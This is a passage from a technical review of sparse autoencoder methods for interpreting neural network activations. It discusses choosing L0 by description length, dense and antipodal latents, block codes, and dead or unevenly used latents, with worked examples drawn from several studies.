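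Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their procedure on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small spots, and wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Choosing the dictionary with the lowest L0 would have selected the nearly whole digits, which are little more than memorised training images.

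#### Where description length and L0 disagree

The criterion can also discourage needless splitting of features. Suppose A and B are features that are either present or absent. A dictionary can give each its own latent, or it can have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second dictionary always has the lower L0, because it never needs two latents at once. The description length is the sum of the latents' entropies, where a latent's entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify whether it is on. The following values are for features that are each present on 10% of inputs.

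| Both present on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Minimizing description length therefore favors the two true features when they are independent and the split version when they mostly occur together. Whether favoring the split version is a fault depends on the aim. A frequent combination may merit its own latent, but a dictionary that includes such a latent no longer lists the network's features separately.

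For hierarchies, the result depends on how the sender encodes the latents. Suppose 20% of inputs contain an animal and 5% contain a bird. A correct dictionary takes 1.01 bits per input if the sender encodes the two latents separately. An absorbed dictionary, with one latent for birds and one for all other animals, takes only 0.90 bits, so description length by itself would favor absorption too. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose sending the "bird" latent only when "animal" is active. This takes 0.88 bits and keeps "animal" active on birds, so it removes the advantage of absorption, but it requires an SAE with a known hierarchy of latents.

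#### Blocks of latents

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) also uses description length, but counts active blocks of latents rather than individual latents. It groups latents into blocks of equal size and limits how many blocks can be active. All the latents in an active block can take any value, including negative ones, so a block can represent a feature with several dimensions, such as the angle of a curve, which an ordinary SAE would divide among many latents.

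Naming active blocks takes fewer bits than naming active latents separately. Suppose 200 of 32,768 latents are active. Naming them one by one takes about 1,750 bits. If they form 50 active blocks of four, out of 8,192 blocks, naming the blocks takes about 440 bits. The values take the same number of bits either way, but the block code is less flexible because latents in the same block have to be available together.

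Fel and colleagues also count the bits needed to correct the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to send the dictionary, so they can compare codes that reconstruct the activation vectors with different accuracy. If the errors are normally distributed and spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, halving the squared error saves half a bit per dimension, or 1,152 bits. Raising L0 from 50 to 200 active latents adds about 2,260 bits, so it reduces the total only if it cuts the squared error to about a quarter or less.

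To decide how much error to tolerate, Fel and colleagues gradually degraded activation vectors from DINOv3, a vision model, and measured how performance changed on three tasks. Performance at identifying and outlining objects hardly dropped until the vectors retained less than about 80% of their variance, while estimating depth required about 90%. The tolerable error therefore depends on what the researchers want to use the vectors for.

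With a tolerated error of 20%, blocks gave a shorter description than an SAE for every dictionary size and every number of active blocks that Fel and colleagues tried. The best blocks had two to four dimensions. Blocks that could use 16 dimensions effectively used about three on average.

They also tested the method on artificial sums of single directions and curved shapes, such as circles and spheres. The block codes recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each component, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The data matched the assumptions behind blocks, so the test shows how an SAE fails when features have several dimensions, but not how many real features are like this. The shorter descriptions suggest that many are, at least in DINOv3. If so, the number of active latents in an SAE partly reflects how finely the SAE splits each feature, and can't be read as the number of features present.

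### A larger synthetic test

The experiments that support a correct L0 used at most 50 features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A few features are common and most are rare, many are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only when its more general parent does. The true L0 is 34. They recommend an SAE with 4,096 latents, on the grounds that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

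Among five kinds of SAE trained with L0 values from 15 to 45, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best and detected them most accurately, but reconstructed the activation vectors poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed well by exploiting chance overlaps between directions, without learning the features. These results, from a setting that includes hierarchies and superposition, support the warning in *Sparse but Wrong* about ranking dictionaries by their reconstruction error at equal L0, though the two papers share their authors.

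The larger test gives less support to the idea that choosing the right L0 solves the problem. In the 50-feature experiment, an SAE with the right L0 recovered every feature. In the larger test, no design performed perfectly, even though the L0 values tested ranged from below the true one to above it. Lower values again produced latents that missed cases, and higher values produced latents that fired wrongly. Because these SAEs have only one latent for every four features, the best L0 should be below the data's true value of 34, by the same reasoning that gave 7.6 for the 25-latent SAEs. Even at that value, some features would have to share a latent or have none. The data are sums of fixed directions by construction, which is the case SAEs are designed for, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect designs that fail here to do no better on real language models.

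## Latents that fire on a large share of inputs

Even an SAE with a low L0 can contain latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues note in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. These latents lack lifetime sparseness because each is active on many inputs. Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are faults in the dictionary or represent features that really are that common.

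### Why a low L0 allows dense latents

An L0 penalty limits only the mean firing density. One latent that fires on half of all tokens therefore incurs the same penalty as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, and training favours the dense latent whenever it reduces the reconstruction error more. TopK doesn't discourage dense latents either, since a latent that is often among the k largest takes up only one of the k places.

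An L1 penalty also grows with activation strength. With the penalties from the earlier single-latent examples, a latent with a true strength of 5 incurs a penalty of 0.04 in the JumpReLU SAE and 0.4 × 4.8, or 1.92, in the L1 SAE. L1 still allows latents that are both frequent and strong, but it pushes training harder toward other arrangements.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents that fired on over 10% of inputs in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated SAEs, whose training includes an L1 penalty. Very sparse SAEs had hardly any of these latents. When the threshold was 1%, Gated SAEs sometimes had more latents above it than JumpReLU SAEs. In the discussion thread *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 would remove the frequently firing latents, but had not checked.

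### The case against dense latents

The main complaint about dense latents is that they are hard to describe. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that a latent is uninformative if it fires on many, possibly unrelated, patterns. This is true of its label, but knowing whether a dense latent is on gives more information about the input than knowing whether a sparse one is. The average is one bit for a latent with a density of 50% and 0.01 bits for one with a density of 0.1%.

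Olmo and colleagues' SAE, which favours latents with a large effect on the model's predictions, had more latents that fire on more than 10% of inputs than a TopK SAE with the same L0 of 32. Human raters found the two SAEs about equally interpretable, but they judged only 32 latents from each. With an L0 of 32, fewer than 320 of the 15,360 latents can fire that often, so the samples probably contained very few such latents.

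Averages over latents have the same weakness. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the extreme example of an SAE in which most latents each respond to one pair of words and a few others reconstruct everything else. The average latent would be easy to interpret, even though the few uninterpretable ones would do most of the reconstruction. They recommend also weighting each latent's interpretability score by how often it fires. In their tests, interpretability tended to fall as firing density rose.

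Dense latents could also be artefacts of training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that latents mix correlated features when L0 is too low, and a latent that responds to several features may fire more often than any one of those features occurs.

### Penalizing high firing density

Three members of the DeepMind team tried to remove dense latents by changing the JumpReLU penalty. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, 2025) adds a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing density. If fⱼ is the density of latent j, the penalty can be written as

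λ[(f₁ + … + fₘ) + (f₁² + … + fₘ²)/f₀]

The first sum is the mean L0. The constant f₀ sets the density at which the second term becomes as large as the first. The following table uses f₀ = 0.1.

| Latents | Mean L0 added | Cost under L0 alone | Cost with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 latent firing on 50% of tokens | 0.5 | 0.5λ | 3.0λ |
| 5 latents firing on 10% each | 0.5 | 0.5λ | 1.0λ |
| 500 latents firing on 0.1% each | 0.5 | 0.5λ | 0.505λ |

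Penalizing only the squared firing densities would be simpler, but it would also discourage rare latents. The mean squared density equals the square of the mean density plus the variance, so for a given L0 the penalty is lowest when all latents fire equally often. Keeping the ordinary L0 term leaves rare latents mostly unaffected.

The researchers trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated the dense latents and did not noticeably change the shape of the rest of the density histogram. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

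The new penalty had a neutral to positive effect on interpretability scores weighted by firing density. Gated SAEs still seemed to score best at low L0. At high L0, the scores of the new SAEs unexpectedly rose with L0. The researchers could not explain this rise and were unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement overall.

A commenter on the post objects that dense latents could be the axes of a dense subspace, meaning a set of directions along which activations vary on most inputs. Splitting them into rarer latents might then improve the interpretability scores but make the dictionary less faithful to the model. For example, suppose a model represents its position in a text along one direction. Twenty latents that each cover a twentieth of the text could reconstruct the position fairly well and would be easy to label, but the dictionary would no longer show that the model uses a single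 running quantity. So the fact that reconstruction gets only slightly worse is not evidence that the dense latents were artefacts.

### Are dense latents intrinsic to the model?

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the model's activations or from SAE training:

1. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace spanned by the dense latents.
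2. They removed this subspace from the activation vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left.
3. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents and trained another SAE.

With the dense subspace removed, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the original and control SAEs had many more. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off early.

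If the training objective produced dense latents from any activations, new ones should have appeared after the removal. The experiment is good evidence that dense latents depend on a particular part of the activation vectors. It is weaker evidence that each latent matches a feature, because many rare features could together make a subspace dense. The control matched the number of latents removed, but may not have matched the amount of variance removed.

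Most dense latents also came in antipodal pairs, with the two latents pointing in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other, multiplied the cosine similarity of their encoder weights by that of their decoder directions, and took the highest product. Two similarities of −0.95, for example, give a score of 0.90. Most latents with a density above 30% scored over 0.9. Near-duplicate latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found none. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

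An antipodal pair lets an SAE represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, even though the SAE's activations cannot be negative. One latent fires when the quantity is above a reference value and the other when it is below. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire together.

The workshop paper also found that SAEs with different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. We would expect this if several dense features are usually present at once, because sparsity identifies the right axes only when features mostly occur separately. Researchers can therefore trust the subspace more than the individual latents.

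### What dense latents do

Sun and colleagues then looked for the functions of dense latents in publicly available JumpReLU SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the dense latents into six kinds.

| Kind | What it tracks | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout |
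| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context binding | One of the main ideas in the current text | Middle layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Last layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activation vectors vary most | One pair in each layer |

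In the last layer, 21 alphabet latents made up 20% of the dense latents, and nullspace latents made up another 40%. The alphabet count implies about 105 dense latents in that layer, of which at least ten must be active on an average token. Across all layers, though, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Those aligned with the principal component were classified but generally have no clear meaning.

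It makes sense for some of these features to be dense. For instance, a model always needs to track its approximate position in a sentence to predict when the sentence will end.

#### Nullspace latents

Nullspace latents show that a latent can have a function even if nobody can describe the tokens on which it fires. The model's final matrix turns an activation vector into a score for every next token, but some directions hardly affect these scores directly. They can still affect the model's confidence because the model rescales each vector to a standard length before applying the matrix. Suppose a vector has a component of 3 in a direction that affects the scores and a component of 4 in a perpendicular direction that does not. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the first component to 0.6. Without the second component, the first would be 1 after rescaling, and the predictions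 would be more confident.

Sun and colleagues removed the directions of nullspace latents from the activation vectors and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model is less certain. Removing one latent's direction lowered the entropy by an especially large amount, and this effect shrank considerably when they kept the rescaling factor fixed, as the explanation predicts. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, so they may do something else.

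#### Context-binding latents

Context-binding latents are evidence against the assumption that a latent has one fixed meaning. The two latents in a pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another.

To test this, Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other. Another language model judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that worked best, 2% to 5% of judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents may work like storage slots for whatever the text is about, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out a general meaning too abstract to label.

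#### Changes across layers

The share of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. The dense subspace changed more. Layers 0 to 4 shared one subspace, layers 10 to 22 shared another, and the last few layers differed from both. Dense latents thus tracked position and word type in the early layers, tracked the content of the text in the middle layers, and controlled the model's output in the last few.

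### Why a dense variable needs two latents

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives antipodal pairs from the training objective. The theory uses the classic objective, with an L1 penalty, non-negative activations and directions of length one, and assumes that the encoder finds the best possible code. In the simplest case, known as rank one, all the data lie along a line, so each input is a single number x. With a very light penalty, the argument goes as follows:

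1. Every latent points either up or down the line. Latents that point the same way can be merged without changing the reconstruction or the sum of the activations, so two latents are always enough.
2. If the offset is b, reconstructing x takes an activation of |x − b|. The total penalty is therefore proportional to the sum of these distances over all inputs.
3. The median minimizes this sum, so the best offset is the median.
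4. If more than half of the inputs have the lowest value, that value is the median. No input lies below it, and one latent is enough. If inputs lie on both sides of the median, the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions.

The following table shows both cases for nine inputs.

| Inputs | Best offset | Latents needed | Density of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | One | 44% |
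| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | Two | 44% |

In the second case, an SAE with an offset of 0 would need only one latent, but its activations would add up to 21 instead of 17. At most half of the inputs can lie on either side of the median, so neither latent can have a density above 50%.

In one dimension, giving a cluster of very high values its own latent would not lower the penalty. In Dorrell's simulations, only two of ten available latents became active, and their activations matched the theory. The simulations also confirmed the switch from two latents to one when a variable is at its minimum more than half the time.

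Dorrell credits Sun and colleagues with finding that dense latents never fire on more than half of tokens and that antipodal pairs disappear when an SAE allows negative activations. Both findings fit the theory. We would expect the second because a single latent can then represent both directions. The Sign-Aware Gated SAE, a recent design listed on Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*, uses one latent in this way to represent opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low".

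The 50% limit is less certain. Sun and colleagues also mention earlier reports of latents that fire on more than half of tokens. The limit depends on the L1 penalty, which JumpReLU and TopK SAEs do not use. In the second example, an offset of 0 produces six activations and an offset of 2 produces eight. With a small L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount for each active latent, the best solution is a single latent with a density of 67%. An L0 penalty can thus allow denser latents than L1 does.

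With more dimensions, the best offset is the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs, and the number of latents needed depends on how many different directions the inputs lie in from that point. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on cross-shaped data, only four became active, one for each arm. Real activation vectors lie in far more directions, and a large enough dictionary would give every input its own latent. The theory explains why a single dense variable becomes a pair, but it doesn't predict how many pairs a real SAE will have.

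### Telling common features from faulty latents

Requiring lifetime sparseness of every latent would exclude features that the model uses on most inputs. Density also depends on how the SAE represents a variable. In the second example above, the same variable could appear as two latents with a density of 44% each, one with 67%, or, if activations can be negative, one with 89%. A threshold such as 10% can therefore only pick out latents that need checking.

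High density can show that a dictionary doesn't suit the activations it is applied to, so a simple check is to measure density on the data and layer used to train the SAE. Dorrell took an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and applied it to layer 10. One latent's density rose from 1–3% to 84–99%, depending on the position in the text. Changing the data can have a similar effect. A latent that responded to stray spaces in ordinary text fired on nearly every indentation space in computer code.

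If a latent is also dense on its training data, researchers can retrain with a higher L0 or a larger dictionary. A latent that mixes features because L0 was too low should then separate into rarer latents, while one that represents a common feature should remain. When Sun and colleagues varied both settings, the latents aligned with the principal component did not disappear or become much more numerous. But a large dictionary can also split a real feature, so a latent's disappearance does not prove that it was faulty.

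The most direct test is to change the activation vector along the latent's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the latent's proposed function. For an antipodal pair, this means treating both latents as one variable. The entropy experiment applied this test to one nullspace direction, with a control for the mechanism, and its result is better evidence of a common feature than high density or a good label could be. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining dense latents are noisy mixtures of rare features, and they consider distinguishing these mixtures from common features an open problem.

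## How evenly the dictionary should be used

Perfect dispersal would rule out both latents that never fire and latents that fire on nearly half of all tokens, but it conflicts with the fact that some concepts are far more common than others.

### Why even use is attractive

Suppose exactly one of ten latents fires on each input. Knowing which one fired gives at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of information, and it reaches that maximum only if all ten fire equally often. If one latent fires on 91% of inputs and the other nine on 1% each, knowing which one fired gives 0.72 bits.

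The same principle applies when several latents fire at once. For a given L0, a code can carry the most information when all latents have the same firing density and fire independently. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, the maximum is about 670 bits per token. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) therefore treats equal use as a natural way to organize a dictionary, assuming that all latents are about equally informative.

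Dead latents also waste capacity. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. The other 22 million used memory and computation without contributing to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues also found in their own experiments that dead latents made reconstruction substantially worse.

### Ten concepts and ten latents

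Suppose that each of 1,000 inputs contains one of ten concepts, and that concept frequencies follow a simple power law, proportional to 1 divided by rank. The concepts then occur on 341, 171, 114, 85, 68, 57, 49, 43, 38 and 34 inputs. If each of ten latents has to fire on exactly 100 inputs, at most five latents can each respond to only one concept: three to the most common concept, and one each to the second and third.

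| Latent | Inputs on which it fires |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100 each with concept 1 |
| 4 | 100 with concept 2 |
| 5 | 100 with concept 3 |
| 6 | 71 with concept 2, 29 with concept 1 |
| 7 | 85 with concept 4, 14 with concept 3, 1 with concept 1 |
| 8 | 68 with concept 5, 32 with concept 9 |
| 9 | 57 with concept 6, 43 with concept 8 |
| 10 | 49 with concept 7, 34 with concept 10, 11 with concept 1, 6 with concept 9 |

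Concept 1 has three latents to itself and shares three more. Concepts 4 to 10 each occur on fewer than 100 inputs, too few to fill a latent, so each has to share. Any other arrangement would also merge these seven concepts and split concepts 1 to 3, which each occur on more than 100 inputs.

Knowing which of these latents fired gives the full 3.32 bits, but only 2.37 of those bits are about the concept. The rest only distinguish between latents that share a concept, such as latents 1, 2 and 3. A dictionary with one latent per concept gives 2.88 bits, all about the concept. The evenly used dictionary therefore carries more information in total but less about the concepts.

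Splitting concept 1 could still be useful if it had three natural subtypes. But when latents are used equally, the number a concept gets depends on how common it is, whether or not it has subtypes. A larger dictionary would reduce merging and increase splitting. With 100 latents firing on 10 inputs each, concept 10 could have three latents to itself, while concept 1 would have 34.

### Fixing how many tokens each latent takes

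Ayonrinde tested equal and unequal use of the dictionary with the feature-choice SAE. TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, whereas feature choice gives each latent a fixed number of tokens per batch, those on which its pre-activation is highest. A related design, mutual choice, works much like BatchTopK.

A fixed quota for each latent does not ensure population sparseness. The earlier comparison of activation methods used input A, with pre-activations (2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5), and input B, with (1.0, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3, −0.6). If each of the five latents must fire on one input, all five fire on A, because A has the higher pre-activation for every latent. A then activates the whole dictionary, including latent 5 despite its negative pre-activation, and B has an empty code. Such an extreme result is unlikely in a large batch, but a quota can still make a latent fire on tokens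 that match it poorly.

In the uniform version, every latent has the same quota. In the power-law version, the quota of the latent with rank i, counting from the most common, is proportional to

1 / (i + β)^α

Ayonrinde chose this formula after measuring firing densities in SAEs that OpenAI had released. It fitted them with an R² of 0.982, where 1 is a perfect fit. For activation vectors the size of GPT-2 small's, α was about 1.0 and β about 6.8. With these values, the most common latent should fire about 130 times as often as the thousandth most common. English word frequencies follow a similar curve, with a β of 2.7.

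For the dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 64, this power law gives about 70 latents a density above 10% and lowers the maximum information from about 670 to about 470 bits per token. If densities follow a power law, we should expect some dense latents as well as many rare ones.

The fit was even closer for latents ranked from 100 to 20,000 (R² = 0.996), but the rarest latents fired less often than the curve predicts. This shortfall began near rank 3,000 in an untrained SAE and near rank 24,000 after training. However, a high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because sorting latents by density always produces a falling curve, and other formulas could fit it well too.

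#### Equal quotas against power-law quotas

The power-law version beat the uniform version by more than 10% in loss recovered, a measure of how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activation vectors. Ayonrinde takes this as further evidence that the network's features are not equally common.

Training could also explain part of the difference. The method starts with a mutual-choice SAE and then fine-tunes it with quotas. The latents already fire at unequal rates by then, so equal quotas may do badly partly because they disrupt those rates.

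Ayonrinde also suggests that latents that happen to be active early in training receive more updates and become useful for more tokens. If so, the power law partly reflects how SAEs learn, and measuring latents does not directly show how common the network's own features are.

Feature-choice SAEs with power-law quotas also recovered more of GPT-2 small's loss than TopK SAEs with the same sparsity. But so did mutual-choice SAEs, which have no quotas. Much of the improvement may therefore come from letting L0 vary between tokens, which both designs do.

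### Why latents die

A dead latent usually cannot recover through ordinary training:

1. Training adjusts a weight only if a small change in it would change the objective.
2. A latent is silent when its pre-activation is negative or, in a TopK SAE, too small to be among the k largest. A small change in its encoder weights normally leaves its activation at zero.
3. With an activation of zero, the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, so changing its direction has no effect either.
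4. If this happens on every input, neither its encoder weights nor its direction receives a gradient. It can fire again only if something else changes, such as the offset that all latents share.

Latents can reach this state gradually. Ayonrinde describes a cycle in which a latent that rarely fires receives few updates, which makes it less useful, so it fires even less.

Chaudhry and colleagues call the problem feature starvation and trace it to overlapping directions. When directions are very similar, a tiny change in the activation vector can switch the best sparse code to a different set of latents. A single-step encoder cannot reproduce these jumps, and they argue that, as a result, training pushes the affected latents permanently below zero.

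TopK SAEs were tested on the same kind of artificial data as the adaptive lasso. Few latents died when the directions were nearly perpendicular. When the typical similarity between two directions was 0.9, 97.7% of latents died at the true L0 of 16. All the directions were equally common, so a correct dictionary would have used every latent about equally. Dead latents can therefore result from a failure of training even when no feature is rare.

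### Reviving them

Resampling gives dead latents new weights during training so that they can start again. Gao and colleagues used two other remedies. They set the encoder's initial weights to the transpose of the decoder's, so each latent begins by responding to its own direction. They also added an auxiliary loss:

‖e − ê‖², with e = x − x̂

Here e is the part of the activation vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and ê is a reconstruction of e from only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. These latents now receive a gradient, which trains them to reconstruct what the rest of the dictionary missed.

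Ayonrinde suspects that many revived latents remain underused and extends the auxiliary loss to "dying" latents. A latent counts as dying if it is in the quarter that fires least often and it fires less than 60% as often as the power law predicts for its rank. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents with an L0 of 197, the latent at rank 24,000 should fire on about 0.10% of tokens, so it would count as dying if it fired on less than 0.06%.

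Two studies report more recent figures. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the auxiliary loss for SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B, while Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B without any remedy.

| SAE | Year | Remedies | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million latents | 2024 | Resampling | 65% |
| OpenAI's tests (Gao and colleagues) | 2025 | None | Up to 90% |
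| GPT-4, 16 million latents (Gao and colleagues) | 2025 | Initialisation and auxiliary loss | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 latents (Chaudhry and colleagues) | 2026 | None | 80% to 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 65,536 latents (Wang and colleagues) | 2026 | Auxiliary loss | Under 0.025% |

The remedies clearly affect the figures, although the rows also differ in model, dictionary size and length of training. The definition of "dead" affects them too. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. A working latent for something that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being counted as dead.

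Feature choice avoids dead latents by giving each latent a quota. In dictionaries of about 6,000 latents, Ayonrinde reports that 9.0% were dead in a standard SAE, 5.1% with resampling and none with feature choice. TopK with its auxiliary loss also had no dead latents, so feature choice had no advantage over it on this measure at this size.

The paper also lists zero dead latents for feature-choice SAEs with 16 million and 34 million latents, but the experiments it describes used at most 24,576 latents. Quotas are harder to meet in very large dictionaries. With 16 million latents, an L0 of 128 and power-law quotas, the rarest latent's quota would reach one token only in batches of about 1.8 million tokens, and the experiments used batches of 1,536. Even when every latent meets its quota, this shows only that the constraint works, since a latent can fire as often as required without representing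 anything.

### The adaptive elastic net

Chaudhry and colleagues tried to prevent starvation by changing the main objective instead of adding a revival loss. Their adaptive elastic net SAE minimizes

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ) + λ₂(z₁² + … + zₘ²)

The first penalty is the adaptive lasso penalty, which has a separate weight for each latent. Training sets each weight by dividing the average activity of the most active 5% of latents by the latent's own recent average, taking the square root and keeping the result between 0.01 and 10. A latent as active as that reference group has a weight of 1, and one with a hundredth of the activity has a weight of 10. The light penalty on highly active latents reduces shrinkage. The second penalty makes the best code change smoothly with the input, so a single-step encoder can follow it more easily.

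The comparison between this SAE and TopK used Pythia 70M, with 4,096 latents and three random seeds. The following averages are for an L0 near 128.

| Measure | TopK | Adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Dead latents | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Share of activity in the busiest tenth of latents | 86.1% | 48.2% |
| Gini coefficient of usage | 0.903 | 0.670 |
| Normalized entropy of usage | 0.755 | 0.899 |
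| Effective number of latents | about 530 | about 1,770 |

Chaudhry and colleagues call the share in the third row "activation mass", but they calculate it from how often latents fire, not how strongly. The effective numbers follow from the normalized entropies.

Perfect evenness is a doubtful goal, so the power law is a more useful comparison. With Ayonrinde's values for α and β, and no density above 100%, a dictionary of this size and L0 would have about 61% of its activity in the busiest tenth of its features and a Gini coefficient of about 0.67. The TopK SAE was much more uneven. The adaptive elastic net had almost the same Gini coefficient as the power law, but less activity in the busiest tenth. The curve was fitted to a different model, so the comparison is only rough.

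#### What the comparison leaves out

The TopK SAEs had no auxiliary loss or resampling, and their encoders did not start as the transpose of the decoder. Chaudhry and colleagues left out revival methods to keep compute similar and to test whether the new objective reduces starvation by itself. The experiment suits that purpose, but it does not show that the adaptive elastic net uses its dictionary more evenly than TopK as researchers normally train it. The usual remedies might revive most of the 12% of latents that were dead, and nobody measured their effect on the Gini coefficient.

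The new objective did not always improve on even this weaker baseline. At an L0 near 16 on Pythia, 6.6% of its latents were dead, compared with 2.3% for TopK. On Llama it had fewer dead latents, but the loss of accuracy was much greater.

| L0 on Llama 3.1 8B | Dead latents, TopK / elastic net | Variance explained, TopK / elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Near 32 | 88% / 55% | 51% / 20% |
| Near 64 | 80% / 45% | 58% / 40% |
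| Near 128 | 80% / 39% | 66% / 47% |

A dictionary that explains only a fifth of the variance is hard to recommend, no matter how many of its latents are alive. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that some latents never fired because training was too short to include enough examples of very rare features. Rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if densities followed the power law throughout the dictionary and L0 was near 128, even the rarest latent would fire about 4,000 times in the period over which they counted dead latents.

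#### Even use can hide duplicates

It is also unclear why the adaptive elastic net evens out usage. Chaudhry and colleagues write that it penalizes busy latents more heavily, but their formula for the weights does the opposite. The squared penalty might be responsible. One latent with an activation of 2 adds 4 to that penalty, while two nearly identical latents with activations of 1 together add only 2. The objective could therefore spread one feature over several similar latents, which would improve the usage figures without adding any features to the dictionary.

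The evidence is mixed on whether the adaptive elastic net produces more sharing between latents than TopK. On Pythia, at an L0 near 32, the 90th percentile of similarity between latents was 0.63 for the adaptive elastic net and 0.33 for TopK, which is consistent with more sharing. On Llama, at an L0 near 128, it was 0.22 for the adaptive elastic net and 0.44 for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues count the higher value as better on Pythia and the lower value as better on Llama.

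The effective rank, a measure in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, can detect duplicate latents, unlike usage entropy and the Gini coefficient. It is computed from the matrix ZᵀZ, where Z is the table of activations, so each entry measures how strongly two latents fire together. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of this matrix's eigenvalues, after scaling them to sum to 1. For the earlier example of four latents that form two duplicate pairs, usage entropy gives four effective latents, but the eigenvalues are 4, 4, 0 and 0, so the effective rank is 2.

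On vision models, the effective rank of a matching pursuit SAE grew steadily as the number of active latents (L0) increased. In standard SAEs, the effective rank soon levelled off because they kept reusing similar groups of latents. Raising L0 therefore does not necessarily make a dictionary's activity more varied.

### Whether more even use makes a better dictionary

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained five kinds of SAE on the same text, each with 65,536 latents, an L0 budget of 128 and the same auxiliary loss. Two are ordinary SAEs that encode one token at a time. The other three encode the average activation vector of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. One of these, Cross-Chunk, is trained to predict the average vector of a neighbouring passage from the same document.

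Utilization was the effective number of latents, based on total activation, divided by the number of live latents sampled. It was 32.5% for Cross-Chunk, more than five times that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. BatchTopK's utilization was therefore below 6.5% even though almost none of its latents were dead, which shows that reviving dead latents does not guarantee even use.

Cross-Chunk was also more useful for finding related passages. Given one passage, the task was to find another from the same document among 749 candidates, when the two had few words in common. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best SAE that encodes single tokens. It also did best at classifying scientific papers by field.

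More even use may have contributed to these results, but the SAEs also differed in their inputs and in what they predicted. Training an SAE to predict a neighbouring passage directly rewards it for encoding information that the two passages share, which is what the retrieval task needs. Averaging also changes how common concepts are, because a concept that occurs on 1% of tokens will be present in most passages of 512 tokens. Cross-Chunk scored lower at steering the model than Mean-Chunk, which reconstructs the average vector of its own passage and had the highest steering score.

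None of these studies shows that better dispersal, with L0 held fixed, makes a dictionary more interpretable or useful. Chaudhry and colleagues leave human interpretability to future work. Jacquier and colleagues applied two penalties to TopK SAEs. With k fixed, both usually raised monosemanticity, but only one tended to reduce the number of dead latents, which suggests that the link between dispersal and interpretability is not simple.

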